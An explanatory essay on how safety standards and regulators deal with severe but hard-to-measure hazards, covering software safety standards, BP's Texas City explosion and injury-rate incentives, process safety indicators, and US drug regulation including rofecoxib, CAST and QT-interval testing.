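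For software, IEC 61508 has no comparable calculation. It instead lists development techniques that become more demanding with each safety integrity level. At level 2 it strongly recommends tests that run every statement in the program, and at level 3 tests that also take every branch. More demanding techniques plausibly make software safer, but a program can pass all these tests and still fail in use.

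Aviation uses a similar approach. RTCA, an American industry body, published DO-178C in 2011, and aviation authorities accept it as a way to get airborne software approved. Software whose failure could be catastrophic is level A, where developers must meet 71 objectives, 30 of them with an independent check. Level D, for minor effects, has 26 objectives, and level E, for software that can't affect safety, has none. Level A tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the result on its own. If an alarm sounds when pressure is high and a valve is shut, that takes three tests, one with both conditions true and two with only one of them true.

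DO-178C doesn't assign a failure rate to any level, so meeting all 71 objectives doesn't show that the software fails as rarely as a regulator wants.

ISO 26262, a road vehicle standard first published in 2011, rates each hazard on the severity of the injury, how often the relevant driving situation occurs, and how easily the driver or others can avoid harm. The three ratings together give a level from A, the least demanding, to D, or no special level, so a severe hazard can still receive a low level or none.

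| Possible harm | Driving situation | Can people avoid it? | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-threatening or fatal | Common | Rarely | D |
| Light or moderate injury | Common | Rarely | B |
| Life-threatening or fatal | Very rare | Rarely | A |

A possible death in a very rare situation can therefore require less rigorous development than a moderate injury in everyday driving. This may be right on expected harm, just as hot handles can deserve attention before rare electrocutions. But the worst outcomes get no extra weight once they are rare enough, even though the ratings don't require measured software failure rates.

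### When nothing has malfunctioned

ISO 26262 covers harm from electronic systems that malfunction. But a driver-assistance camera can mistake the pale side of a lorry for bright sky, so that the car fails to brake, even though no part has broken and the software has followed its specification. This hazard could fall outside ISO 26262, however carefully a company applied the standard.

ISO addressed the gap with a provisional document in 2019 and a full standard, ISO 21448, in 2022. It requires manufacturers to look for situations in which a working system could cause harm, test the ones they know about, and search for others through simulation and road driving. Manufacturers set their own criteria for acceptable remaining risk and have to justify them.

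The eleven-year gap between the two standards is weaker evidence for the claim than it first appears. When the first was published, engineers had established ways to analyse a broken sensor but no general test of whether a car interprets a street correctly, and they still had no such test when ISO 21448 was published in 2022. By then, more cars relied on cameras and software to interpret the road, which made leaving the hazard out harder to defend. ISO 21448 covers the hazard by letting manufacturers choose the acceptance criteria, so two companies can both conform while accepting different amounts of risk.

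### Does a stricter process make failures rarer?

An assessor on a software project checks plans, requirements, review records and test results, and whether each requirement can be traced to code and a test. Two assessors can largely agree on these checks, which is why process requirements fit the drafting rules. But they could also agree that a company had followed the process carefully even if it had built the wrong software. There is little evidence on whether all this work reduces dangerous failures.

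In *Does Software Process Improvement Reduce the Severity of Defects?*, Harter, Kemerer and Slaughter (2012) analysed 7,545 defects from projects at a large software company. They found that a more mature process made a defect less likely to be severe, especially in large or complex systems. The benefit was smaller when the requirements were unclear or incomplete. The study covered only one company and compared defects rather than accidents, so the result doesn't show how much safer a medical pump becomes when it moves from class B to class C.

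German and Mooney (2001), in *Air Vehicle Software Static Code Analysis*, reported on software for the C-130J military transport that had already gone through DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C. Analysts found no discernible difference in defect levels between the level A and level B code. But level A had 66 objectives and level B had 65, with more independent checks at level A, so the comparison can't show whether either was better than a much looser process. The programming language seemed to matter more. Code in SPARK, a restricted language that allows mathematical checks, had far fewer anomalies.

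Many failures also start before anyone writes code. *Out of Control*, a study by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, examined 34 incidents involving industrial control systems and traced 15 to the specification, five to design and implementation, and seven to changes made after the system entered service. The sample is small and contains only systems that failed, so it can't give a failure rate, but it suggests that checking code against its requirements misses a large share of the causes.

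The same weakness appears in aviation, where the overall safety record is very good. In October 2008 a Qantas Airbus A330 pitched down twice off Western Australia, injuring at least 119 people. Australian investigators found that a design limitation in the flight-control computer's algorithm left it unable to handle a particular pattern of false sensor readings. This was the only known case in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340. Strict development, backup systems, trained pilots and decades of learning from incidents probably all helped to keep the number that low, but nobody has separated their effects.

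Rating a hazard by its severity also requires somebody to judge that severity correctly. Boeing rated unintended activation of MCAS, a flight-control function on the 737 MAX, as "major" in normal flight, two steps below "catastrophic", because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond quickly. In 2018 and 2019, MCAS acted on false readings from a single sensor, as its design allowed, and two crashes killed 346 people. Boeing could have tested its assumption much more realistically. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that its simulator tests of pilots' responses had not reproduced the sensor failure and the several alarms it would set off.

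## What happened when oil refineries tracked injuries instead of explosion risk?

Oil companies distinguish personal safety, which concerns falls, cuts and vehicle accidents, from process safety, which concerns fires, explosions and toxic releases from the plant itself. Hopkins explained in *Thinking about process safety indicators* (2009) that most injuries and even most deaths come from personal safety hazards, so a company's injury statistics are a poor guide to its risk of an explosion. BP nevertheless used injury statistics to judge that risk at its American refineries. The results are unusually well documented because two investigations examined BP's internal records after an explosion at its Texas City refinery in 2005.

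### The explosion at Texas City

On the morning of 23 March 2005, operators restarted a 170-foot distillation tower after maintenance. For more than three hours they pumped flammable liquid into it while the outlet valve was closed. The gauge showed the level falling, and a high-level alarm failed to sound. The tower overflowed, its relief valves opened, and liquid shot out of the top of a 113-foot stack. The liquid evaporated into a cloud that caught fire, probably when an idling pickup truck backfired. The explosion injured 180 people and killed 15 contractors in and around temporary trailers that BP had placed as close as 121 feet from the base of the stack.

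This account comes from the *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) by the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB). The CSB found that the same stack had released flammable material in eight earlier serious incidents. BP investigated two of them as safety incidents, and three don't appear in any BP database. In the five years before the explosion, the liquid had also risen above the gauge's range in over three-quarters of the tower's startups.

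### What BP counted and what it paid for

BP's main safety measure was the recordable injury rate, which is the number of injuries needing more than first aid per 200,000 hours worked, or roughly per 100 full-time workers a year. The official American version leaves out deaths. BP included them, but counted a death the same as a cut that needed stitches. The Texas City refinery's rate was a third of the industry average, and in July 2004 its managers reported a "best ever" figure to a visiting senior executive.

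Process safety worsened over the same period. Leaks and other losses of containment rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. A furnace pipe burst in March 2004 and caused a fire that did $30 million of damage, and three workers died in two other accidents that year. BP still raised the site's bonuses. Half of the bonus depended on cutting costs and a tenth on safety, and in 2003–2004 the only safety measure was the recordable injury rate.

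On CSB's recommendation, BP set up the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), known as the Baker Panel after its chairman, former Secretary of State James Baker. The panel found that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for acceptable process safety at all five of its American refineries, which gave it a "false sense of confidence". It added that BP was not alone in this. OSHA, the workplace safety regulator, tended to miss the same kind of risk because it concentrated its inspections on sites with high injury rates.

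BP's vice-president for health and safety in refining told investigators that executives had considered intervening further at Texas City but did not, because injury rates had improved. His statement is the best evidence that the injury rate affected a decision.

But executives also had direct warnings. A 2002 study they received described serious concerns about a major accident, and the site's business plan, dated eight days before the explosion, warned that the refinery would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months". Cost-cutting is an obvious rival explanation. Maintenance spending fell by 41 per cent between 1992 and 1999, and BP ordered further deep cuts for 2005. The CSB blamed cost-cutting directly, but the Baker Panel could not conclude whether BP had ever deliberately withheld safety funding to save money.

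BP also had measures of explosion risk at Texas City. It counted leaks, and its process safety staff tracked overdue repairs and inspections. But executives had no measure of this risk that they could compare across companies. Every firm calculated the injury rate in much the same way, whereas CSB found that the industry had no standard indicators of process safety. The consultancy whose benchmarks guided many of BP's priorities had none either. The case therefore supports the claim that a number everyone can compare may displace a more relevant one that only local staff understand, which is narrower than the general claim about measurability.

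Consultants who surveyed the refinery shortly before the explosion offered another explanation, that injuries immediately affected how managers were judged, while neglected equipment might not fail until someone else was in charge. Workers thought their managers were "too worried about seat belts".

Five years later the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon exploded in the Gulf of Mexico while working for BP, killing 11 people. Managers from BP and the rig's owner, Transocean, were on board that day, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that cost anyone a day's work. Transocean later told its shareholders that 2010 was its best year ever for safety, on measures based mainly on incident rates. *The impact of the BP baker report* (Rodríguez, Payne and colleagues, 2011) cites the disaster as evidence that even a single company can fail to learn from its own accidents. The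 rig's record shows that a rig with a low injury rate can still have a catastrophe, but it doesn't establish that the injury rate helped to cause this one.

### Why effort moves to the measured task

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published a multitask model of why rewarding one part of a job can damage another. In the model, an employee divides effort among several tasks, and the employer can measure some of them better than others. The version below omits the original's random noise and risk aversion but keeps the main effect.

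Suppose a refinery manager puts effort x into preventing injuries and effort y into preventing explosions. The company pays a bonus of b for each unit of x, because it can see the injury rate. It pays nothing for y, but the manager has other reasons to prevent explosions, such as conscience and professional pride, which are worth m per unit. The manager's benefit, after subtracting the cost of the effort, is

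bx + my − ½x² − ½y² − kxy.

The last term makes the tasks interact. If k is positive, work on one task makes work on the other more costly, because both draw on the same hours, staff and budget. The manager increases each effort until another unit costs as much as it brings in, which gives

x + ky = b and y + kx = m.

Solving these two equations for k between 0 and 1, where neither effort is negative, gives

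x = (b − km)/(1 − k²) and y = (m − kb)/(1 − k²).

The bonus b has a minus sign in the formula for y, so a larger bonus for preventing injuries reduces the effort put into preventing explosions. Let m = 6 and k = 0.5, and suppose each unit of x prevents one unit of harm and each unit of y prevents three.

| Bonus for preventing injuries (b) | Effort on injuries (x) | Effort on explosions (y) | Total harm prevented |
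|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 9 | 8 | 2 | 14 |
| 12 | 12 | 0 | 12 |

Doubling the bonus triples the effort on injuries, but total harm increases. A company that looked only at injuries would consider the bonus a great success.

The result depends on k. If k is zero, effort on preventing explosions stays at 6 regardless of the bonus. If k is negative, a larger bonus raises effort on preventing both injuries and explosions. This could happen if the same walk around the plant turned up both loose handrails and corroded pipes. A company therefore can't assume every injury bonus is harmful.

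Refineries could fix this by also paying bonuses for explosion prevention, but they would need a way to measure it. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that an employer who can't measure an important task may do better to reduce the bonus for the measurable one, or even to pay a fixed salary.

BP unintentionally came close to testing the model at Texas City. Until 2003, the site's bonus formula included the share of process safety tasks it completed, such as fixing problems found in audits. BP then removed that measure, which in the model lowers m. If m falls from 6 to 4.5 and b stays at 6, effort on explosions falls from 4 to 2, while effort on injuries rises from 4 to 5. At the refinery, the completion rate fell from 95 per cent in 2002 to 79 per cent in 2004, against a target of 90. The process safety manager said it had fallen since BP changed the formula. This is decent evidence that the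 reward mattered, but it comes from one site with no comparison group.

The model may fit cost-cutting better than injury prevention. Savings were also easy to measure, they counted five times as much as safety toward the bonus, and postponing a repair saves money directly. Hopkins still thinks the small safety bonus had an effect. He argues that bonuses work partly through praise and pride, which would help explain why the reported injury rate was so low when safety determined only a tenth of the bonus.

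### When the number itself stops being accurate

In the multitask model, the injury rate can be perfectly accurate while explosion prevention suffers. According to Goodhart's law, a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it to control behaviour, so rewarding a low injury rate can also make the rate a worse measure of injuries. Texas City's own 2005 business plan stated that the site was not reporting every incident because people feared the consequences.

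A recent survey suggests this is still common. Oguz Erkal, Bowley and colleagues (2025) surveyed 72 companies for the *CSRA Annual Safety in Practice Report*. Of these, 24 tied pay to safety measures, and 21 of those used the recordable injury rate. Companies that did so described workers afraid to report injuries and managers who tried to get injuries reclassified so they wouldn't count. When one company stopped tying pay to the rate, its recorded injuries jumped, which it took as a sign of more honest reporting.

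The same survey found that the recorded rate rose by an average of about 30 per cent at companies that had come to doubt the measure and considered alternatives. People may have begun to report injuries they would once have hidden, or more people may have been hurt once managers stopped watching the number. Comparing harms that are very hard to hide, such as deaths and hospital admissions, would help to settle the question.

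Managers can distort measures of safety work in subtler ways. Hopkins points out that they can train more people by shortening the course, or close more audit findings by dealing with each one less thoroughly. Neither involves lying, so they can do it in good conscience. Understating how often equipment fails does take some dishonesty, which is one reason Hopkins prefers to reward low failure rates.

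### Do fewer small injuries mean fewer disasters?

Many safety professionals would defend the injury rate by arguing that small and large accidents have the same causes. The idea goes back to Herbert Heinrich, an American insurance engineer who wrote in 1931 that for every accident causing a major injury there were 29 that caused minor injuries and 300 that caused none. People usually draw these figures as a triangle with the major injury at the top, which can suggest that preventing the accidents at the bottom will also prevent major injuries.

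The ratio alone can't support that conclusion. Suppose an industry has 1,000 minor injuries and two deaths a year. Work at height or near high-pressure equipment causes 200 of the injuries and both deaths, while tripping and handling tools cause the other 800 injuries. Eliminating those 800 would cut injuries by 80 per cent without preventing either death. Hopkins, citing the safety researcher Andrew Hale, says that many commentators have misread the triangle in this way, by treating minor accidents in general as precursors of major ones.

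The belief that personal and process safety go together persisted after the Texas City explosion. Two years after the Baker Panel reported, Rodríguez and colleagues surveyed subscribers to a process safety mailing list. Of the 331 who had read at least part of the panel's report, 77 per cent thought the two were positively related, and 132 people chose the answer that one cannot exist without the other. Only about 8 per cent of those invited took part, but they were mostly experienced specialists. They may be right that well-run companies tend to do both well, but BP's record contradicts the stronger view that one guarantees the other.

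Companies have begun to sort incidents by what could have happened instead of what did. A spanner that falls ten metres and misses everyone then ranks above a paper cut, because it could have killed someone. In the survey by Oguz Erkal and colleagues, 47 of the 72 companies had a programme for preventing serious injuries and deaths. Those that had adopted the "energy wheel", a tool that helps crews spot hazards by looking for sources of energy, also reduced their recordable injury rate by about 43 per cent on average. If the tool caused the decline, working on severe hazards can reduce minor ones as well, which is the case of a negative k. But the companies chose to adopt the tool, and may have been improving safety in other ways.

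A more basic weakness is that the injury rate is noisy. *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* (Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues, 2020) found that recordable injuries in construction were "almost entirely random". (TRIR stands for total recordable incident rate, another name for the recordable injury rate.) A company with 500 full-time workers and five injuries in a year has a rate of 1.0, but its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.43 to 2.34. To report a rate of 1.0 accurately to one decimal place, a company would need about 300 million hours of work, or 150,000 full-time workers for a year. Measuring any rate to within 5 per cent takes about 1,500 events, far more injuries than most companies have.

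In one example, a contractor with an injury rate of 1.4 over 980,000 hours looks much worse than one with a rate of 0.8 over 6 million hours. But their confidence intervals, 0.69 to 2.95 and 0.54 to 1.19, overlap, so the difference could easily be due to chance. A client that chooses the second contractor on this evidence, or pays a manager for a similar drop in the rate, may be rewarding luck.

The study also found no discernible association between the injury rate and deaths. ENR, a construction trade publication, quotes the study's claim to have debunked the idea that lowering the injury rate reduces the risk of high-impact events. That claim seems too strong, because if the injury rate is mostly noise and deaths are rarer still, a real link between them would be hard to detect. The size of the dataset is also puzzling. Hallowell and colleagues report over 3 trillion hours of work over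 17 years, obtained through a collaboration with ten construction companies, but that would require about 88 million full-time workers. Because the finding about deaths depends on the data, it deserves less weight than the confidence intervals, which are easy to check and don't depend on the total hours.

### Lead and lag indicators

The usual proposal after Texas City was to replace "lagging" indicators, which count things that have already gone wrong, with "leading" ones, which give warning beforehand. The Baker Panel partly blamed BP's troubles on its reliance on lagging indicators. Hopkins thinks this misdiagnoses the problem, because days lost to injury measured personal safety, and a leading indicator of personal safety would have been no better a guide to explosion risk. The panel's most important proposal was for BP to count fires, explosions, leaks and process-related injuries, all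 of which are lagging indicators.

He found that experts used the two words inconsistently, and that separating three sorts of measurement was more useful. For alarms like the one that failed to sound at Texas City, a company could record how many it tested on schedule, how many failed the test, or how many failed when operators needed them. A dangerous plant can get a perfect score on the first measure, because it might test every alarm on time and find half of them broken.

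Hopkins would count failures in real use wherever they happen often enough to give a meaningful rate, because they are closest to the disaster. If they are too rare, he would count test failures, and if those are also too rare, he would measure the testing itself. The right measure therefore depends on scale. A whole industry may have enough deaths each year to show a trend, while a single refinery may have to count leaks.

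Even a seemingly simple event needs a long definition before anyone can count it. The Baker Panel's definition of a fire listed nine kinds, including soot inside a distillation tower and a short circuit in a 120-volt switch, and excluded others, such as a fire in an office rubbish bin.

### The industry's new indicators

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) asked the United Steelworkers union and the American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's trade association, to write a standard for process safety indicators together. API published it in 2010 as Recommended Practice 754. It sorts the indicators into four tiers, from accidents down to the routine work that should prevent them.

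| Tier | What it counts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Releases with serious consequences, or above a set quantity | The Texas City explosion |
| 2 | Releases with lesser consequences, or above a lower quantity | A leak that burns one worker, who needs treatment but misses no work |
| 3 | Occasions when the plant came closer to a release | A startup in which liquid rises above the range of the gauge |
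| 4 | Whether people carry out the work that keeps the plant safe | The share of maintenance tasks completed by their due date |

The standard defines Tier 1 and 2 events and has companies divide the count by hours worked, so that they can publish comparable rates. Sites choose their own Tier 3 and 4 indicators and use them internally.

The CSB welcomed the framework but listed nine serious shortcomings in its *Recommendations Status Change Summary*, which records its decisions of 2012 and 2013. Only the first two tiers were standardised, and their events would probably be too rare to be a useful measure of safety at a single site or even at most companies. This is the problem behind the rule of three. A refinery that averages one Tier 1 event a year has a 37 per cent chance of a year without any. If its risk doubles, the chance is still 14 per cent, so a year without an event is only weak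 evidence that the risk is low. Tier 3 and 4 events are much more frequent, but nobody can compare them across companies. API had standardised the indicators that were easiest to define and left each site to define the ones that might give early warning.

CSB also objected that the standard could miss small leaks that controls had kept below the reporting threshold, even though such leaks may be useful warnings. It criticised the committee that wrote the standard for having no statisticians and far too many industry representatives. The union took part in 10 of the 11 meetings and calls that CSB reviewed, then withdrew in August 2009 in protest at the balance of votes. The standard's weaknesses may therefore reflect the committee's membership as well as the difficulty of measuring early warnings.

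API's third edition, published in 2021, made severity weighting compulsory, so a deadly explosion no longer counts the same as a modest release. This corrects one of the worst features of the injury rate. In October 2022 CSB deemed the new edition an "acceptable alternative" to what it had asked for. CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2022) notes that the committee still lacked regulators, environmental groups and independent scientists, but does not address the earlier objection that the counts are too small.

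Many companies have been slow to change what they reward. At a hearing in Houston, a CSB board member said that seven years after the Texas City explosion, investigators were still finding bonuses tied to injury rates (CSB, 2012).

### Have the changes prevented disasters?

There is little evidence that the new indicators predict or prevent major accidents. CSB's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion*, published in March 2025, lists the standard among the industry's improvements but gives no accident figures to support this. A good test would be hard to run because companies didn't count Tier 1 events uniformly before 2010, which leaves no consistent baseline, and the worst disasters are too rare for a before-and-after comparison at any one company.

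Every death at Texas City occurred in or near a trailer, and in October 2005 CSB urged API to keep occupied trailers away from dangerous equipment. API wrote a new standard that bans lightweight wooden trailers from hazardous areas, and CSB was satisfied by March 2008. The request for indicators, by contrast, took more than fifteen years to close. An inspector can check where a trailer stands without estimating the probability of an explosion. The difference in timing is good evidence that a severe hazard gets a firm requirement sooner when someone finds something easy to check.

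The Husky refinery in Superior, Wisconsin, moved contractors' trailers off the site in the early 2000s, and from 2013 it required blast-resistant trailers during major maintenance. An operator who was in a thick-walled control room when the refinery exploded in 2018 told investigators that such protection had been worth the money. One survivor's opinion can't establish how many lives the changes saved, but how strong walls protect people is much better understood than how safety indicators do.

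Even safeguards that were easy to check could be slow to enter industry guidance. CSB also asked API to warn refineries against open stacks like the one at Texas City and to recommend flares, which burn off escaping vapour safely. Anyone can see whether a stack has a flare, but API took about seven years, until January 2014, to publish a guide that met the request. The obstacle was more likely cost than difficulty of checking. In 2002, BP's engineers had proposed connecting the Texas City stack to a flare, but the company chose a cheaper option.

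## How has drug regulation dealt with severe harms that trials cannot detect?

Drug regulators rarely have a safeguard as simple as the strong walls that can protect refinery workers from an explosion nobody can predict. A drug has to enter the body to work, and a harm that strikes one patient in 10,000 may depend on something unusual about that patient. Regulators still have to decide whether to allow the drug, usually after trials far too small to show such a harm. In the United States, they have relied on broad legal powers, proxy measures and monitoring after approval, with very uneven results.

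### What Congress changed after each disaster

The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 dealt mainly with purity and labels. Manufacturers had to list any of eleven dangerous ingredients, such as opium and alcohol, and Junod reports in *FDA and Clinical Drug Trials* that this alone led many to stop using them. The Act did not require manufacturers to test a drug before selling it. Chemists could check a medicine for opium, but the kind of study needed to find out whether it cured anything hardly existed.

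The law could also keep regulators from stopping a severe harm even when they had good evidence of it. The Supreme Court ruled in 1911 that the 1906 Pure Food and Drug Act did not cover false claims of a cure, and Congress then banned such claims only where the seller intended to defraud. In the 1930s the FDA seized Banbar, a mixture of milk sugar and horsetail sold as a cure for diabetes, which some diabetics were taking instead of insulin. The seller produced letters from grateful customers, and officials matched some of the letters with death certificates showing that the writers had died of diabetes. The court still found no intent to defraud, and Banbar stayed on sale.

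In 1937 a Tennessee company dissolved sulfanilamide, a new drug for bacterial infections, in a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze and sold the mixture without testing it on animals or people. It killed 105 people, according to *The Role of the Food and Drug Administration in Drug Development*. The FDA could seize the remaining bottles only because the company had called the product an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol when it didn't. A bill to replace the 1906 Act had by then been stuck in Congress for five years, according to *Part II* of the FDA's official history. The bill became law in June 1938.

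The new Act made companies show that a drug was safe before they sold it, using "all methods reasonably applicable", but didn't specify any methods. The FDA didn't publish its first guidance for industry until 1949, according to *Food and drug administration's critical path initiative and innovations in drug development*, and that guidance covered how to judge the toxicity of chemicals in food. Junod observes that the agency's powers grew after disasters while the science of testing failed to keep pace. Congress was therefore willing to regulate a severe hazard before specifying how to test for it, which the ISO/IEC drafting rules would not allow. It probably helped that a simple animal test would have shown that the elixir was toxic, so nobody had to invent a method for the case Congress had in mind.

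Thalidomide, a sleeping pill popular in Europe, caused severe birth defects when women took it early in pregnancy. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept it off the American market under the 1938 Act. She was mainly worried about nerve damage in adults, a lesser harm that doctors had already noticed, and that concern delayed the drug until the birth defects came to light. But the company had sent samples to thousands of American doctors, who gave them to patients without saying that the drug was experimental. Junod puts the number of affected American babies at more than a dozen.

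Congress responded to thalidomide in 1962 with amendments best known for requiring proof that a drug works. Thalidomide's problem was safety, and critics have complained about the mismatch ever since. Charles Hooper and David Henderson, in an article excerpted in Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters*, argue that the law would have done little or nothing to prevent the tragedy and has since cost many lives by reducing the number of new drugs. They are right that proof of efficacy wouldn't have revealed birth defects. But the amendments also addressed the way thalidomide had reached American patients, by requiring patients' informed consent to experimental drugs, tightening control over who could hand them out, and giving the FDA power to withdraw drugs.

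Researchers knew how to measure a drug's efficacy, but they had no comparable method for birth defects. In 1948 the British statistician Austin Bradford Hill published a trial that randomly assigned tuberculosis patients to streptomycin or to a comparison group, and others were developing the approach for other diseases. The 1962 law required "adequate and well-controlled" studies, and by 1970 FDA regulations defined such studies and called for positive results from at least two of them. For birth defects, even animal tests could mislead. *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise* notes that thalidomide does not cause them in pregnant rats and mice, the usual laboratory animals, although researchers later reproduced them in rabbits.

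This is fairly good evidence for the claim about measurability, because a severe harm created the political will while the most detailed requirement covered something else that people could measure. But an ineffective drug is hardly a minor hazard if patients take it instead of one that works, as the deaths of Banbar's customers had shown. The efficacy requirement also had a separate history. Senator Estes Kefauver's original bill was mostly about drug prices, according to *Orphans in the Market*, and his hearings had exposed poor research well before the thalidomide scandal.

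### What 1,500 patients can show

Regulators took until the 1990s to agree on how many people should take a new drug before approval. ICH E1, a guideline that American, European and Japanese regulators negotiated with the drug industry, covers drugs for long-term use against conditions that aren't life-threatening. FDA published the American version as *The Extent of Population Exposure to Assess Clinical Safety* (1995). The European regulator's web page, EMA's *ICH E1 Population exposure*, still listed the guideline as current in 2026. If no one in a group of patients suffers a particular harm, the rule of three gives the smallest risk of that harm that a group of that size can rule out.

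| Patients who take the drug | For how long | Risk that a clean record would rule out |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,500 in total | Any length of time | More than 1 in 500 |
| 300 to 600 of them | Six months | More than 1 in 100 to 1 in 200 |
| 100 of them | A year | More than 3 in 100 |

A harm that affects one patient in 10,000 has only a 14 per cent chance of appearing even once among 1,500 people. If a million people take the drug, it will injure about 100 of them. Harms that take a long time to develop are even easier to miss. If a drug injures one patient in 200 after the first six months, there is a 61 per cent chance that none of the 100 patients in the one-year group will be injured.

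The FDA does not expect trials before approval to characterise harms that affect fewer than one patient in 1,000, and it describes the choice of 100 patients for a year as largely a matter of judgement and practicality. It says companies should test more people if animal studies or similar drugs suggest a particular danger, if the benefit is small, or if the evidence of benefit comes from a proxy measure. These exceptions make sense, but the first only helps when someone already suspects the harm. Japan accepted as few as 500 patients because it required monitoring after approval, so regulators were already treating early sales as part of the safety test.

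### Why rofecoxib's heart attacks were hard to see

The rule of three works for harms that almost never happen without the drug. Heart attacks happen anyway, so a trial has to detect a change in how often they occur, which takes many more patients.

Rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx, was a painkiller that caused fewer stomach ulcers than older drugs. The FDA approved it in May 1999. About 5,000 people had taken it in trials, more than three times the ICH E1 total, and those trials had shown no increase in heart attacks. In 2000 a trial called VIGOR compared it with naproxen, an older painkiller, in about 8,000 arthritis patients. Rofecoxib caused fewer serious stomach problems, but 20 patients taking it had heart attacks, against 4 taking naproxen. Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart. Since nobody in the trial had taken a placebo, the results couldn't show whether naproxen had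 lowered the risk or rofecoxib had raised it.

The APPROVe trial compared rofecoxib with a placebo to see whether the drug prevented growths in the bowel. Heart attacks, strokes and other clotting events affected 46 of the 1,287 patients on rofecoxib and 26 of the 1,299 on placebo. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and his colleagues later estimated that rofecoxib had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States, although the estimate depends on how well risks from a few studies apply to everyone who took it.

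In APPROVe, there were 1.5 clotting events per 100 patient-years on rofecoxib and 0.78 on placebo (a patient-year is one person taking a drug for a year). That is roughly one extra event for every 140 people treated for a year, so this was not a particularly rare harm. But a trial with two equal groups would need about 100 events, or some 8,700 patient-years, to have a 90 per cent chance of detecting the difference. A company that only just met ICH E1 might collect about 360 patient-years on its drug if most of the 1,500 patients took it for a month.

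The FDA missed the risk in 1999 because it was hard to measure, but that explains less of the delay in changing the label after VIGOR. The agency's advisers discussed the heart attacks in February 2001, but the label didn't mention them until April 2002, after more than a year of negotiation. The FDA had no power to order the change at the time.

### Suppressing irregular heartbeats

A proxy can help if it appears far more often, or far sooner, than the harm. Medicine calls such proxies surrogate endpoints, and regulators use them both to decide whether a drug works and to look for danger. More than one in ten new drug approvals since 1992 have used the accelerated route based on a surrogate, according to *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals*.

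The best-known failure involved extra heartbeats. People who often have them after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors in the 1980s gave many of these patients drugs that suppressed the beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether this saved lives. The researchers assigned patients at random only after a drug had suppressed their extra beats, so the proxy, the number of extra beats, had improved in everyone who might get the drug. NEJM Journal Watch's *Final Report CAST Study* (1991) gives the result for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide. After an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients taking them had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo, which is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated.

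A drug's effect on deaths can be written as

effect on deaths = effect through the proxy + effect by every other route.

A surrogate is reliable only if the drug has almost no effect on the outcome except through the surrogate, a condition the statistician Ross Prentice formalized in 1989. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), the drugs' other effects were large and harmful. Extra heartbeats, the surrogate, may mostly have been a sign of a damaged heart, so that suppressing them did little good, while the drugs did something dangerous that the surrogate couldn't reveal and the researchers could not fully identify. Non-fatal problems such as fainting were about equally common with the drugs and with placebo, so counting milder side effects wouldn't have given a warning either.

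The harm was common enough that a trial of 1,500 people found it in under a year, once someone organised one that counted deaths. An accepted proxy had made such a trial seem unnecessary. This is a different problem from having no way to measure a severe harm, and arguably a worse one. The researchers continued with a third drug, moricizine, and *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) describes how they changed the entry rules to find patients at greater risk of serious arrhythmias. They stopped that part early too, after more patients died in the first two weeks on the drug than without it.

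### Using a proxy as a warning

Several common drugs, including the hay fever pill terfenadine and the heartburn drug cisapride, left the American market around 2000 because they could occasionally set off torsades de pointes, an arrhythmia that can kill. With most of them, the arrhythmia was so rare that ordinary trials had little chance of showing it. It can occur when a drug blocks a channel that lets potassium out of heart cells, which lengthens the QT interval. This interval, normally about 400 milliseconds, is the time on a heart trace from the start of the heart muscle's electrical activation to the end of its recovery.

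By the rule of three, showing that a drug causes an arrhythmia in fewer than one patient in 50,000 would require 150,000 patients without a case. Under ICH E14, a 2005 guideline, companies measure the QT interval instead. They usually compare the drug with a placebo in a few dozen healthy volunteers. The result is reassuring if the upper confidence limit for the average lengthening is below 10 milliseconds, a change no volunteer would notice.

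A longer QT interval is a better proxy than extra heartbeats because it reflects delayed electrical recovery, which is part of how the arrhythmia torsades starts. But delayed recovery alone isn't enough to cause torsades. Amiodarone, a heart drug, lengthens the QT interval considerably but rarely causes torsades. Verapamil blocks the same potassium channel but also blocks a calcium current, which seems to protect the heart. Moxifloxacin is a widely used antibiotic even though it lengthens the interval slightly, and researchers commonly give it to some volunteers to show that their study can detect a small lengthening.

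ICH E14 has therefore probably prevented deaths and also discouraged companies from developing some safe drugs. Nobody can count the drugs they abandoned, so it is hard to judge whether the guideline has done more good than harm. Regulators have made it more flexible. Since 2015 companies have been able to use data from early trials in place of a dedicated study, and since 2022 they have also been able to combine human results with laboratory tests on heart-cell channels.

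Hy's law, named after the liver specialist Hyman Zimmerman, combines two blood tests. Injured liver cells leak enzymes, so a rise in enzymes shows damage. But many safe drugs cause a modest rise that goes away, so enzymes alone are a poor guide. Bilirubin, a waste product that the liver removes, builds up when so many cells are injured that the liver stops working properly. The FDA's 2009 guidance applies the law to patients whose enzymes are at least three times the normal limit and whose bilirubin is more than twice the limit, with no blocked bile duct or other explanation. Zimmerman had found that at least one in ten such patients died or, in more recent experience, needed a transplant.

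That ratio gives a way to estimate a risk too rare to observe. If 1,500 patients take a drug and none meets the criteria, the rule of three puts the rate of meeting them below 1 in 500, and the rate of fatal liver injury below about 1 in 5,000. The proxy makes the trial about ten times as informative, but still can't rule out a risk of 1 in 10,000.

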